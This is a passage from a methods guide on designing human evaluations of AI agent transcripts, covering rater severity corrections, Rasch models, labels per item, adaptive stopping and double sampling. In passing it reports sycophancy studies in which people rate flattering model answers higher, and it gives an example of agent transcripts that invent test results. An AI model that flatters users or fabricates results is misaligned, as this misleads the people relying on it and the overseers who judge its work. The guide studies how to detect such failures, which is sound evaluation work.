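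The systems' similar averages may also have lowered alpha, because there was little difference in quality for the raters to agree on. Of the 125 averages in Mohsin's table of individual raters, 122 are values that 21 whole-number scores could produce, so the raters may have given one score per filing instead of one per answer. Mohsin's text lists Claude as the most factually accurate system, with 4.10, but the raters' scores for Gemini average 4.21.

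### How many raters a comparison needs

Researchers who ignore differences between raters will plan studies that are too small. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by resampling existing ratings. They simulated two models that label items. One gave labels like those of human raters, and the other gave similar labels but with 30% changed at random. They asked how many human ratings it takes to show that the first model is better.

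One version of the simulation drew new raters for every item, so no rater's habits carried over from one item to the next. The other kept the same raters for all items or for a batch of 20. The table shows the smallest total that gave a significant result when models were scored on how closely their labels matched the distribution of human labels.

| | Ratings per item, new raters each time | Ratings per item, same raters kept | Total ratings |
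|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 40 | 100 | 1,000 in both cases |
| Toxicity of online comments | 9 | 20 | 500, rising to 1,000 |

When models were scored on whether they matched the most common human label for each comment, accounting for differences between raters increased the total number of ratings from 500 to 2,500, but one rating per comment was still the best choice.

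These numbers are approximate, because Pandita and colleagues tested few panel sizes above ten and none above 100. They are also impractical for long outputs, since 100 ratings of a transcript that takes 25 minutes to rate would require about 42 hours. But the warning applies even more strongly to long outputs, because they usually have few raters.

### Three ways to correct for severity

The simplest correction is to standardise each rater's scores by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation. The raters don't have to rate the same outputs, but each must receive a similar mix, which random assignment provides on average. If one person rates only agent A and another only agent B, both agents will average zero after standardising, even if A is much better. A less extreme imbalance still hides part of the difference. If A is truly one point better, and one rater's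 outputs are 80% from A while the other's are 80% from B, subtracting each rater's average shrinks the gap to 0.64 points.

Standardising also needs enough scores from each rater. With the standard deviations assumed earlier, a rater's average over 20 outputs has a standard error of 0.22. Over five outputs it is 0.45, so correcting for severity would add more error than it removes.

Generalizability analysis estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) gives raters, test items and occasions as examples of such sources. The method changes no scores, but it predicts how reliable they would be with a different number of raters. If the same m raters score every output, the reliability of a ranking is

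σ²(quality) / (σ²(quality) + σ²(interaction and noise)/m)

For a decision that depends on the score itself, such as releasing a product only if it averages at least 4, severity matters, so the denominator also includes σ²(severity)/m. With three raters and the earlier figures, reliability is 0.84 for a ranking and 0.79 for the score itself.

At least some outputs need two or more raters, because otherwise the analysis can't separate an output's quality from one rater's particular reaction to it or from noise. The analysis can also understate real differences if it counts every personal reaction as error, including a reasonable preference for short reports.

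*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) applied this method to expert ratings of mathematics lessons. The 63 raters had passed a certification exam and met every two weeks to keep their standards aligned. Even so, on four criteria, differences between teachers accounted for only 9% to 15% of the variation relevant to ranking them. These figures are for a single rating of part of a lesson, so averages over many lessons and raters would be more reliable. A single rating of one excerpt from an agent's run may be similarly weak evidence about the agent.

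The many-facet Rasch model, also from educational testing, does adjust the scores. As Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) set out in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, it gives the odds that a rater chooses one score rather than the score just below it:

log(P(score c) / P(score c − 1)) = quality − rater severity − criterion severity − threshold for c

Criterion severity accounts for some qualities, such as coherence, being harder to score highly on than others. The threshold accounts for some steps on the scale being harder to reach than others. If a lenient rater is three times as likely to give an output a 4 as a 3, a rater whose severity is one unit higher is 1.1 times as likely to give it a 4 as a 3.

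The model estimates severity by comparing raters on the outputs they share, so raters don't all need a similar mix of outputs. But shared outputs must link all the raters, at least indirectly. If A and B rate some of the same outputs, and so do B and C, the model can compare A with C. If two groups of raters share no outputs, the model can't distinguish a stricter group from one that received worse outputs. Assuming that both groups have the same average severity would make any difference in strictness look like a difference in quality, and assuming that both sets of outputs have the same average quality would hide any real difference between them.

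In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) used the model to rank 19 sources of news summaries, including human writers, from the scores of 15 raters. In the raw averages, T5 led the AI models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above all the other sources, including the human writers. The researchers conclude that lenient or harsh raters had distorted the raw ranking.

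This conclusion is doubtful. Most raters had scored all 19 summaries of each article they were given, so differences in severity should already have largely cancelled out. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also had to fit the model separately for each source, because they couldn't estimate a joint version. The 19 sets of estimates may therefore not share a common zero, which a ranking requires. They describe the work as a proof of concept, and it is better evidence that some raters were unusually strict than that the new ranking is right.

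Correcting for severity also doesn't make raters value the same things. Cong and colleagues fitted the model to scores from three experts and five crowd workers, and separately to scores from seven of the larger language models in their study. The two sets of quality estimates had a rank correlation of 0.41, which rose to 0.69 when they left out the crowd workers. The crowd workers may have judged different qualities or been less consistent, but strictness alone would not explain the change.

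Panels that mix people and models also need outputs that both have rated. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used Rasch models on ratings of hate speech and found that nine language models differed systematically from people in severity. If people rate one agent and a model rates another, the comparison between the agents will also reflect the raters' difference in severity.

### Preferences that most raters share

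All three corrections compare raters with one another, so they can't detect a preference that everyone has. Personal biases largely cancel out in a large panel, but averaging doesn't reduce a shared bias such as the crowd workers' preference for literal translations. Suppose agent A's reports are truly 0.1 points better than agent B's, but B's are longer and nearly everyone adds 0.3 points for the extra length. B will appear about 0.2 points better, however large the panel is.

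Length is a likely candidate. In Yang, Chen and colleagues' *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising lawyers compared pairs of legal documents that a model had been instructed to make excellent, good or intermediate. They chose the higher-level document 66.9% of the time, but those documents also tended to be longer. For 300 further comparisons, the researchers regenerated the lower-level document to reverse which of the two was longer. *JudgmentBench* estimates that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the higher-level document.

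That estimate assumes that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it. It also implies that when the worse document was longer, the lawyers chose it somewhat more often than the better one. Yang and colleagues caution that this preference for longer documents may not be a bias, because careful legal work often needs more words to cover exceptions, and the longer versions may have contained more substance. But the median comparison took under two minutes, so the lawyers had little time to check whether the extra text was useful.

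Human preference for longer responses varies widely between datasets. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of models that act as judges, found the strongest preference in Hindi, where people chose the longer response in 85.6% of comparisons on relevance. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed, chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%.

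People also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In both experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of flattering responses 9% higher than that of other responses. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user pushed for wrong answers in a separate test, that version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions. Yet participants rated it 0.78 points lower on respect, 0.64 lower on satisfaction and 0.52 lower on trust, all on five-point scales.

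The participants may have disliked its tone rather than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both. There also seems to be a limit to how much flattery people like. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the ordinary model and two versions told to flatter more. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose as responses went from critical to neutral or mildly supportive, then fell when the responses became openly flattering. Someone who reads another person's transcript may be less susceptible to flattery because it isn't aimed at them.

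The evidence on confidence is less direct. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people accepted more wrong answers from a model after it was trained on human approval, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of a confident tone from other ways of being convincing.

An organisation can test for a shared preference by changing the suspected feature while keeping the substance fixed. For example, an editor could shorten some reports without removing any findings and have new raters score both versions. If the shorter versions score lower, the raters are rewarding length itself. The organisation then has to decide whether its readers want longer reports.

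### When disagreement reflects values

For some questions, correcting raters who differ from the rest is a mistake. Pandita and colleagues summarise this view, known as perspectivism, which treats variation in labels as information about people's different viewpoints, especially on subjects such as toxicity and hate speech. Averages can hide these differences. If half of the readers give a report 5 and the other half give it 1, its average is 3, the same as for a report that everyone finds mediocre. But the first report suits half of its readers very well, and its developer might offer a second version for the rest.

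Majority voting can also overrule the same people every time. If a joke offends one group that makes up 20% of users, the majority will almost always rate it harmless. Correcting for severity can have the same effect. Suppose a blind rater gives low scores to reports with charts that screen-reading software can't describe. If most of the reports have such charts, standardising will treat much of this as strictness and raise the scores, even though the reports are worse for that reader. The strongest reason to keep every individual rating, along with relevant facts about who gave it, is that pooling ratings means deciding whose experience counts before anyone has discussed it.

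This argument doesn't apply to questions with a correct answer. The number 48 in the library's settings file means hours, so a program that treats it as days is wrong even if 60% of raters approve it. The split is still useful because it shows that the error is easy to miss and that the transcript may need a more careful reader, but it should not be used as the final verdict or a training target.

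Showing raters each other's evidence is one way to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart. A rater who sees the documentation page should change their verdict on the library program, but a rater who prefers short reports can hear every argument for long ones and still reasonably keep that preference.

Many rating questions mix fact and preference. Raters answering "Is this a good report?" judge both whether its claims are true and whether they like its length and style. An organisation that asks about these separately can correct factual errors and keep the full range of preferences. Pass-or-fail questions can also hide a choice of standard, because raters may agree that the agent rounded a fee wrongly but disagree about whether a one-cent error should fail the run. The library has to set that standard before rating starts, since neither a vote nor a statistical model can determine how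 much error the library will accept.

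## More ratings per transcript or more transcripts

An organisation that can afford 900 ratings could collect one rating on each of 900 transcripts or three on each of 300. Taking the majority vote of three ratings makes each verdict more reliable but leaves the other 600 transcripts unrated. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the right choice depends on the objective. Comparing systems usually calls for more transcripts, while a verdict on one transcript may need several ratings. For training data, the choice depends on the model and on how accurate the raters are.

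### One label per item when comparing systems

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, studied this choice when human labels are used to pick the better of two classifiers, programs that give yes-or-no answers, such as an automated judge that passes or fails transcripts. The worse classifier is right with probability p and the better one with probability p + ε. Each human label is right with probability q > ½, and the organiser picks the classifier that matches more labels. With a budget of k labels, the organiser can label k items once each, or label k/m items m times each and take the majority label for each item. Dorner and Hardt proved that, for a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better classifier.

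Suppose two automated judges are right on 80% and 85% of transcripts, human raters are right on 80%, and all errors are independent. With 900 ratings in total, the better judge scores higher against the human ratings about 95% of the time if each transcript gets one rating, 90% if each gets three, and 87% if each gets five.

A simple argument shows why. Score an item +1 if only the better classifier matches the label, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is (2q − 1)ε, which is 0.03 in the example. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, gives

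P(the better classifier fails to win) ≤ e^(−n × (average score)²/2)

where n is the number of items. Three labels per item cut n to a third, so the average score has to grow by a factor of √3, or 1.73, to compensate. A majority of three multiplies it by

1 + 2q(1 − q)

This is never more than 1.5, and it is 1.32 when q is 0.8.

This argument compares two upper limits on the error, and one could be looser than the other, so it isn't a proof. Dorner and Hardt therefore used Cramér's theorem, which gives the actual rate at which the error falls in large samples. If an item scores +1 with probability x, −1 with probability y and 0 with probability z, the error with n items falls roughly as (2√(xy) + z)ⁿ. In the example, each label lowers the logarithm of the error by 0.00156 when items get one label and by 0.00091 when they get three.

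They conjecture that the result also holds for small budgets. To check, they computed exact probabilities for almost five billion combinations of accuracies and sample sizes, comparing one label per item with three or eleven. Under their assumptions, single labels never did worse, apart from differences of about one in a trillion, which they attribute to rounding.

Dorner and Hardt list several exceptions. The most important one for agents is the cost of obtaining another item. Another exception applies when someone needs to know a classifier's actual accuracy. In the example, the better judge is right on 85% of transcripts but would match only 71% of single ratings and 78% of majority verdicts.

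The theorem can also fail if raters make more mistakes on items that the better classifier gets right. This could happen if an agent's confident last message misleads both the worse classifier and some of the raters. Voting then helps if most raters aren't misled, and hurts otherwise. When Dorner and Hardt let labels favour the worse classifier in this way, single labels still did better in two thirds of the combinations they tried.

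Comparing two agents differs slightly from comparing two classifiers, because each agent produces its own transcripts and raters judge them separately. Rating more transcripts once each is still usually better, but not when failures are rare and raters are accurate. Suppose both agents fail on about 1% of tasks and raters are right 90% of the time. Single ratings flag about 11% of transcripts, nearly all of them wrongly. A majority of three flags only 3.7%, and the reduction in false alarms outweighs having a third as many transcripts. For these raters, single ratings are better once the failure rate exceeds about 2.5%.

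### Rankings of many systems

Translation research supports the advice to rate each output once. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had three professional translators mark the errors in every system's version of 181 documents, with 15 systems for German and 13 for Chinese. The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing from these ratings, and measured how often a repeat study preserved the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first. Rankings were consistently more stable when n documents were rated once each than when n/2 documents were rated twice.

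Stability also depended on how documents were assigned to raters. For German, it roughly doubled compared with unrestricted assignment when the same rater judged all systems' versions of a document, so that the rater's severity affected every system equally. Riley and colleagues caution that their advice may not suit raters with less expertise. A stable ranking can still be wrong if all the raters share a preference, as the crowd workers who favoured literal translations did.

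An organisation that mainly wants to find the best system can save more by rating weak systems less often. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) first rate five outputs from every system. They then choose the next system at random, with probability inversely proportional to its current rank, so the leader is three times as likely to be chosen as the third-placed system. The rater gets an output from the chosen system that nobody has rated yet.

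They tested this on past ratings from 37 translation contests, which averaged 15 systems and 570 items each. They measured success with a rank correlation that penalises mistakes near the top of the ranking most heavily. It averaged 0.951 with the adaptive method and 0.924 when every system received the same number of ratings. The organisers of the 2026 WMT translation contest have since adopted adaptive sampling.

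Adaptive sampling can make comparisons unfair if some systems have been rated only on easy items. Zouhar and colleagues correct for this by modeling each score as the sum of the system's quality and the item's difficulty, then predicting the missing scores. When easy items came first, this raised the correlation from 0.849 to 0.903. They also warn that raters may become stricter as the share of good outputs grows. They treat the cost of producing an output as negligible, which is reasonable for a translation but not for a long agent run.

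### Measuring the spread of opinion

More ratings per item can be better when the aim is to predict how opinions divide. Suppose half of all readers find a comment offensive, and one model predicts 50% while another predicts 60%. A single rating is either 0 or 1, so the first model is always off by 0.5. The second is off by 0.4 or 0.6, which also averages 0.5. With one rating per comment, the models would have the same average error even over a million such comments. With 100 ratings per comment, the first model is off by about 0.04 and the second by about 0.10.

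In simulations based on seven datasets, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that the best way to divide a fixed number of ratings depended on how they compared models. When they used average error, collecting more ratings on fewer items, up to 100 per item, made the better model easier to detect. With 1,000 items, this comparison needed at least 25 ratings per item to reach statistical significance. When they counted only the number of items on which each model was closer, more items with fewer ratings each worked better.

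These simulations favour repeated ratings more than real evaluations may. Each additional human rating per item came with an additional response from each model, so some of the improvement came from averaging out the models' randomness. Homan and colleagues also treated ratings of different items as independent, even though one person usually rates many items.

Pandita and colleagues tracked individual raters in some of their simulations, but they also added model responses along with human ones. Besides the safety and toxicity data, they resampled ratings of offensive language from people in 21 countries. On this dataset, the best number of ratings per item ranged from one to 100, depending on the measure they used to score the models, so an organisation has to choose its measure before it divides the budget.

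### When another transcript costs money

Running an agent for hours can cost more than having someone rate the result. Let g be the cost of producing a transcript and c the cost of one rating. Each of n transcripts gets m ratings, and the organisation averages all the scores. If B is the variance in quality between transcripts and W is the variance between ratings of the same transcript, then

variance of the average = (B + W/m)/n

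total cost = n(g + cm)

For a fixed budget, the best m minimises the product of the two, because n cancels out:

(B + W/m)(g + cm) = Bg + Wc + Bcm + Wg/m

Only the last two terms depend on m. Their sum is smallest when Bc = Wg/m², which gives

m = √((g/c) × (W/B))

The best number of ratings per transcript therefore rises only with the square root of the transcript's cost and of the disagreement between raters. If W and B are equal and a rating costs $5, a $2 run gives 0.63, so one rating is best, and a $50 run gives 3.2, or about three. The table shows the cost of reaching a given precision, relative to using one rating per transcript.

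| Ratings per transcript | $2 run, $5 rating | $50 run, $5 rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1.62 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 0.82 |

With the $50 run, $5,500 pays for 100 transcripts rated once or about 85 rated three times. Two more ratings on each transcript are well worth having 15 fewer transcripts. Most of the benefit comes from the second rating, so two ratings are nearly as good as three.

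Since m has to be a whole number, going from m to m + 1 ratings per transcript is worthwhile only if (g/c) × (W/B) is greater than m(m + 1). With equal variances, a second rating is worthwhile only if a run costs more than twice as much as a rating. Long transcripts often don't meet this condition because reading them is expensive. If an expert earns $100 an hour and takes 25 minutes to rate a transcript, a rating costs about $42, so the run would have to cost more than about $83 to justify a second one.

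The two variances may not be equal. With the earlier figures for a five-point scale (a standard deviation of 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for interaction and noise), W/B is 0.56, and the best number of ratings per transcript in the $50 run is two instead of three. If raters catch 40% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of sound transcripts, and 20% of transcripts are failures, W/B is about 2.8. The best number for the same run is then five if the organisation uses the average share of flags.

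A pilot with two independent ratings on each of about 50 transcripts can estimate both variances. Half the average squared difference between the two ratings estimates W, and the covariance between them estimates B. Errors that raters share increase the estimate of B, so the formula gives fewer ratings per transcript.

Running both agents on the same tasks increases the best number of ratings per transcript. Hard tasks lower both agents' scores, so much of the variation in quality cancels out when comparing the agents, while disagreement between raters remains. If the two agents' quality has a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, the effective value of B halves, and the best number of ratings per transcript for the $50 run rises from three to between four and five.

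The cost g should include everything needed to get one more transcript. For a benchmark, this may include writing a new task and its tests, which can cost far more than running the agent. If transcripts already exist, as when an agent has been working for customers, g is close to zero and one rating per transcript is usually best. If there are only 200 transcripts and no way to get more, any money left after each has been rated once can only be spent on rating the same transcripts again.

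### Training data

Early research on training data often favoured repeated labels. Ipeirotis and colleagues compared strategies at equal total cost on eight datasets, using simulated labellers who were right 60% of the time. When a new item cost three times as much as a label, training on the majority vote of five labellers produced better models than training on single labels on seven datasets and tied on the eighth.

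Keeping the disagreement between labelers worked even better. An item with three "fail" labels and two "pass" labels entered the training data twice, once as a failure with a weight of 0.6 and once as a pass with a weight of 0.4. Training on these weighted copies beat training on majority labels on all eight datasets, but the advantage disappeared when labelers were right 80% of the time.

*To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2014) ignored the cost of new items and found more mixed results. With simulated workers who were right 55% of the time, relabelling improved the trained classifier on 5 of 12 datasets. These were the five with at least 100 input features, where the classifier could more easily fit mistaken labels. In other simulations, more flexible kinds of model also benefited more from relabelling.

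Relabelling helped most when workers were moderately accurate. A majority vote adds little when workers are close to chance, and very accurate workers make few errors to correct. Relabelling also helped more when the total number of labels was small. In one simulation with workers who were right 75% of the time, single labels overtook repeated ones at a total of about 60,000 labels. With workers who were right 55% of the time, this happened at about 4,000. At 25 minutes per transcript, 60,000 ratings would take 25,000 hours, so most projects with long transcripts have a small total by this standard.

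But these were small models that learned everything from the labelled examples. Language models are pretrained on large amounts of text before they are trained on ratings, so they may need fewer examples to tell a pattern from a mistake. Dorner and Hardt cite two relevant studies. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) found that labelling more examples was better than relabelling for fine-tuning language models at realistic error rates. A 2023 study by Wei and colleagues found that when disagreement is common, training on each label separately works better than combining the labels first.

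One explanation is that the model averages ratings across similar transcripts. If 100 transcripts with invented test results get one rating each, and 80 of those ratings are failures, a model that recognises the similarity can learn that inventing test results counts as a failure. It will also learn the mistakes that raters share, whether the organisation spends its budget on more transcripts or more ratings per transcript.

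Reward models learn from human preferences to score outputs, and those scores guide the training of another model. Dorner and Hardt point out that predicting which of two outputs a person prefers is also a yes-or-no task. Their theorem therefore implies that a test of which of two reward models predicts preferences better should use one rating on each of many pairs. The theorem does not cover training a reward model. The findings on fine-tuning suggest that more pairs would help there too, but those findings come from other tasks.

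For example, Lv and colleagues collected three judgments for each pair of research reports. With the same number of judgments, they could have covered almost 17,000 pairs once each. The repeated judgments let them measure agreement, but a few hundred pairs with three judgments each would have been enough for that. Dorner and Hardt likewise suggest first collecting several labels per item on a small sample, to find problems with the instructions or the choice of raters.

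Models that learn to predict the full range of human answers need repeated ratings of each item. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) trained models on labels from 3 to 100 annotators per item. As annotators were added, the models improved more slowly at ranking items by ambiguity than on other measures, because that ranking depends on how common the minority answers are. Labeling every item as slightly uncertain requires no extra ratings, but it does not teach a model which items people disagree about.

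### Stopping when the verdict is clear

Rating more transcripts doesn't improve the verdict on a particular one. An organisation can still avoid unnecessary ratings by asking two raters first and a third only if they disagree. If the first two agree, the third could not change the majority, so the verdict always matches that of a full panel of three. For independent raters who are each right with probability p, the average number of ratings is 2 + 2p(1 − p). At an accuracy of 0.7, this is 2.42 instead of 3, which saves about 15 minutes per transcript if each rating takes 25 minutes.

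A better rule is to keep adding raters until one side leads by a set number of votes. This is a simple case of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The table is for raters who are right 70% of the time and whose errors are independent.

| Rule | Average ratings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always three | 3 | 78.4% |
| Two, and a third if they disagree | 2.4 | 78.4% |
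| Always five | 5 | 83.7% |
| Up to five, stopping at three matching votes | 3.9 | 83.7% |
| Until one side leads by two | 3.4 | 84.5% |
| Until one side leads by three | 6.4 | 92.7% |

A fixed panel needs 13 raters to exceed the accuracy in the last row. The adaptive rule does better because it collects few ratings on clear cases and more on close ones. It also takes longer, because later raters can't start until earlier ones finish and some transcripts need many ratings. Even with a required lead of only two, about 7% of transcripts need more than six ratings.

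The advice for comparisons still holds with adaptive stopping, which adds a third rater only when the first two disagree. This takes between 2 and 2.5 labels per item on average. By the Hoeffding argument, the average score would have to grow by a factor of the square root of that number to justify the extra labels, but the majority vote increases it by less.

In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) tried a different way of avoiding unnecessary ratings. In their dataset, 94 annotators answered questions about cropped street images, such as whether an object was a person. Each of the 196,446 questions originally received between 5 and 12 answers, more than a million in total. The researchers used a statistical model to predict whether an annotator would disagree with the eventual majority, based on the image, the annotator and the type of question. They then simulated cancelling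 the assignments most likely to produce a dissenting answer.

Cancelling 22% of the assignments left 99% of the majority verdicts unchanged, and cancelling 61% left 96% unchanged. A simpler rule used no predictions and cancelled further answers from known annotators once a question had been answered, with hourly updates. It cancelled 69% of the assignments and left 96.5% of the verdicts unchanged.

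These savings would probably be smaller for transcripts, because the annotators spent about a second on each question and disagreed with the majority only 4% of the time. Liao and colleagues also measured quality by agreement with the full panel, so they couldn't tell whether the panel was right. Cancelling likely dissenters could do harm on transcripts. In the library example, the rater most likely to disagree may be the only one who knows to check the units.

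### When the first raters agree on the wrong answer

Stopping after two matching ratings relies on agreement being good evidence that the verdict is right. In the example with 15% misleading transcripts, the first two raters agree on the wrong verdict for 49% of the misleading ones, which then get no more ratings. Requiring one verdict to lead by three ratings instead of two raises overall accuracy from 82% to 85%, but lowers accuracy on the misleading transcripts from 16% to 7%.

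Like any majority vote, the rule also works badly when raters miss most failures. If each rater catches 40% of failures, the first two will both pass 36% of them. A better rule is to stop when the probability of failure, calculated from the raters' sensitivity and specificity, is high or low enough. If 20% of transcripts are failures and these raters wrongly flag 2% of sound ones, two flags make failure 99% likely. Two passes still leave a 9% chance of failure, and five leave about 2%.

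Ipeirotis and colleagues found a related problem when they bought extra labels for the items with the most evenly divided votes. This worked better at first than labelling every item equally often, but later did worse. Most of the labels went to a small set of items with persistent disagreement, while items with a few matching but wrong labels never got more.

A measure that takes the number of votes into account did better. It starts by treating every possible share of positive votes as equally likely, then uses the votes so far to calculate the probability that most raters would disagree with the current majority. This probability is 6% for three votes to none and about 2% for 60 votes to 40, so the unanimous item should get the next label. The measure avoids wasting labels on items that are already settled, but it still assumes that most raters would be right.

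An organisation can check that assumption by having a random sample of transcripts read again, whether or not the first raters agreed. The new reader should be a careful rater or look for different things. If the new reader checks 10% of the transcripts the first raters agreed on and overturns many of the verdicts, the stopping rule is ending the rating too early.

The table sets out the best starting design for each purpose and the conditions under which another design is better.

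| Purpose | Best starting design | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two systems | One rating on each of as many transcripts as possible | With equal variances, a transcript costs more than twice as much as a rating; accurate raters are judging very rare failures; or no more transcripts are available |
| Find the best of many systems | One rating per output, with more outputs from the leading systems | The organisation also needs precise scores for weak systems |
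| Measure how opinions divide | Many ratings on fewer items | Only the number of items on which each model comes closer matters |
| Train a model | One rating on each of many examples | Examples are expensive, or a small dataset has many label errors |
| Reach a verdict on one transcript | More ratings until the probability of failure is high or low enough | Most raters would make the same mistake, so the transcript needs a different kind of reader |

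## Adding a small set of careful ratings

An organisation can have cheap raters read every transcript and careful raters read a random subset. Comparing the two sets of ratings on that subset shows how far off the cheap ratings are on average, so the organisation can correct the overall result. Statisticians call this double sampling. Erdem (1984), in *Three Phase Sampling for Misclassified Binary Data*, credits it to Tenenbein, who described it in 1970 for items that fall into one of two categories.

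### Correcting a failure rate

Suppose cheap raters read 1,000 transcripts and flag 150 as failures. Careful raters read a random 200 of the 1,000, and we assume for now that their verdicts are correct.

| | Careful rater says failure | Careful rater says sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap rater flagged it | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| Cheap rater passed it | 16 | 156 | 172 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

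In this subset, 24 of the 28 flagged transcripts were failures, and so were 16 of the 172 that the cheap raters passed. If the same proportions hold for all 1,000, the number of failures is

150 × 24/28 + 850 × 16/172 = 129 + 79 = 208

| Ratings used | Estimated failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cheap | 15.0% | 12.8% to 17.2% |
| 200 careful | 20.0% | 14.5% to 25.5% |
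| Both | 20.8% | 16.2% to 25.3% |

The cheap ratings alone give the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't account for the failures that cheap raters miss. Collecting more cheap ratings would make the interval narrower but leave it centered on the wrong value.

The same estimate can be written in a form that also works for scores on a scale:

estimate = careful average in the subset + λ × (cheap average over all transcripts − cheap average in the subset)

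Cheap raters flagged 14% of the subset and 15% of all the transcripts, so the subset probably contains slightly too few failures. The best λ is the average increase in the careful rating when the cheap rating rises by one. Here it is 24/28 − 16/172 = 0.76, so the corrected estimate is 20% + 0.76 × 1% = 20.8%.

With that λ, the variance of the estimate is about

σ²(1 − r²)/n + σ²r²/N

Here σ² is the variance of the careful ratings, r is the correlation between cheap and careful ratings, n is the number of transcripts with careful ratings, and N is the total number of transcripts. The cheap ratings predict a share r² of the variation in the careful ones, and this part averages out over all N transcripts. The rest averages out only over the n carefully rated transcripts. In the example, r is 0.66, and the combined estimate is as precise as about 308 careful ratings alone.

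In *Prediction-powered inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extended this approach to predictions from machine-learning systems and to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients. For an average, their method sets λ to 1, which adds the average difference between careful and cheap ratings to the average cheap rating. In the example this difference is 6 points, so the estimate is 21%. They proved that their confidence intervals are valid whatever errors the predictions contain. In one test, it took 449 human labels to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, but only 189 when a model had also classified the remaining million-plus images.

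Fixing λ at 1 keeps the estimate unbiased no matter how few careful ratings there are, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves for yes-or-no ratings. Estimating the best λ usually gives a more precise result, but very few careful ratings may not be enough to estimate it well.

### When the combination saves money

Suppose a cheap rating costs c and a careful one costs C. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when the share of transcripts that get a careful rating is

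n/N = √((c/C) × (1 − r²)/r²)

With that split, the cost of reaching a given precision, relative to using careful ratings alone, is

(√(1 − r²) + r√(c/C))²

This is below 1, so the combination is cheaper, when

r > 2√(c/C) / (1 + c/C)

If careful ratings cost ten times as much as cheap ones, r has to exceed about 0.58.

| Cost of a careful rating ÷ cost of a cheap one | Break-even r | Relative cost at r = 0.5 | Relative cost at r = 0.7 | Relative cost at r = 0.9 |
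|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 0.78 | 1.23 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 33 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.28 |

The combination is less worthwhile for longer outputs, as are large panels. In the earlier example, a careful rating cost 33 times as much as a cheap one for a one-line answer but only 4.3 times as much for a long transcript. To be worth buying, the cheap ratings therefore need a correlation of 0.78 instead of 0.34. Raters who catch 40% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of sound transcripts have a correlation of only 0.52 when 20% of transcripts are failures. Paying them to read every transcript would waste money even if a careful rating cost ten times as much as one of theirs.

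The table applies when the transcripts already exist. If the organisation has to pay for each new run, every transcript that gets only a cheap rating costs more, so the break-even correlation rises.

Some organisations have more than two kinds of rater. Erdem's example is a survey of farmland, in which satellite images cover the most ground, aerial photographs cover part of it, and people visit a few fields. In one of Erdem's calculations, the cheapest method costs a fiftieth as much as a visit and is wrong 10% of the time, while the middle one costs a fifth as much and is wrong 5% of the time. If 10% of fields grow the crop, the estimate from all three methods has a variance 34% lower than one from visits alone and 12% lower than one from satellite images and visits. For transcripts, a language model might rate all of them, postgraduates some and domain experts a few. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered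 Inference* (2026) shows how to divide the budget among several sources. In its tests, the best plan shifted from cheap predictors to more accurate and expensive ones as the budget grew.

### Errors that every cheap rater makes

Double sampling corrects for errors that all the cheap raters share, which voting cannot do. Suppose a quarter of an agent's failures come from misread units and no cheap rater checks units. A careful rater who checks them will find some of these failures in the random subset, and their rate there can be used to estimate how many are in the rest. The correction depends only on the average difference between cheap and careful ratings, so it doesn't require knowing why the cheap raters were wrong or how their errors are related.

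Methods that use no careful ratings have to make an assumption about those errors. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect labels and allows their errors to share causes that the analyst has recorded. It assumes that the errors are otherwise independent, given those causes and the correct answer. The analyst can't record a cause they don't know about, such as raters ignoring units.

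The transcripts for careful rating have to be chosen at random. If careful raters choose the ones that look interesting, the subset will contain too many failures and the correction will be wrong. The organisation can sample some kinds of transcript more often than others, but it then has to know each transcript's chance of selection and give more weight to those less likely to be chosen.

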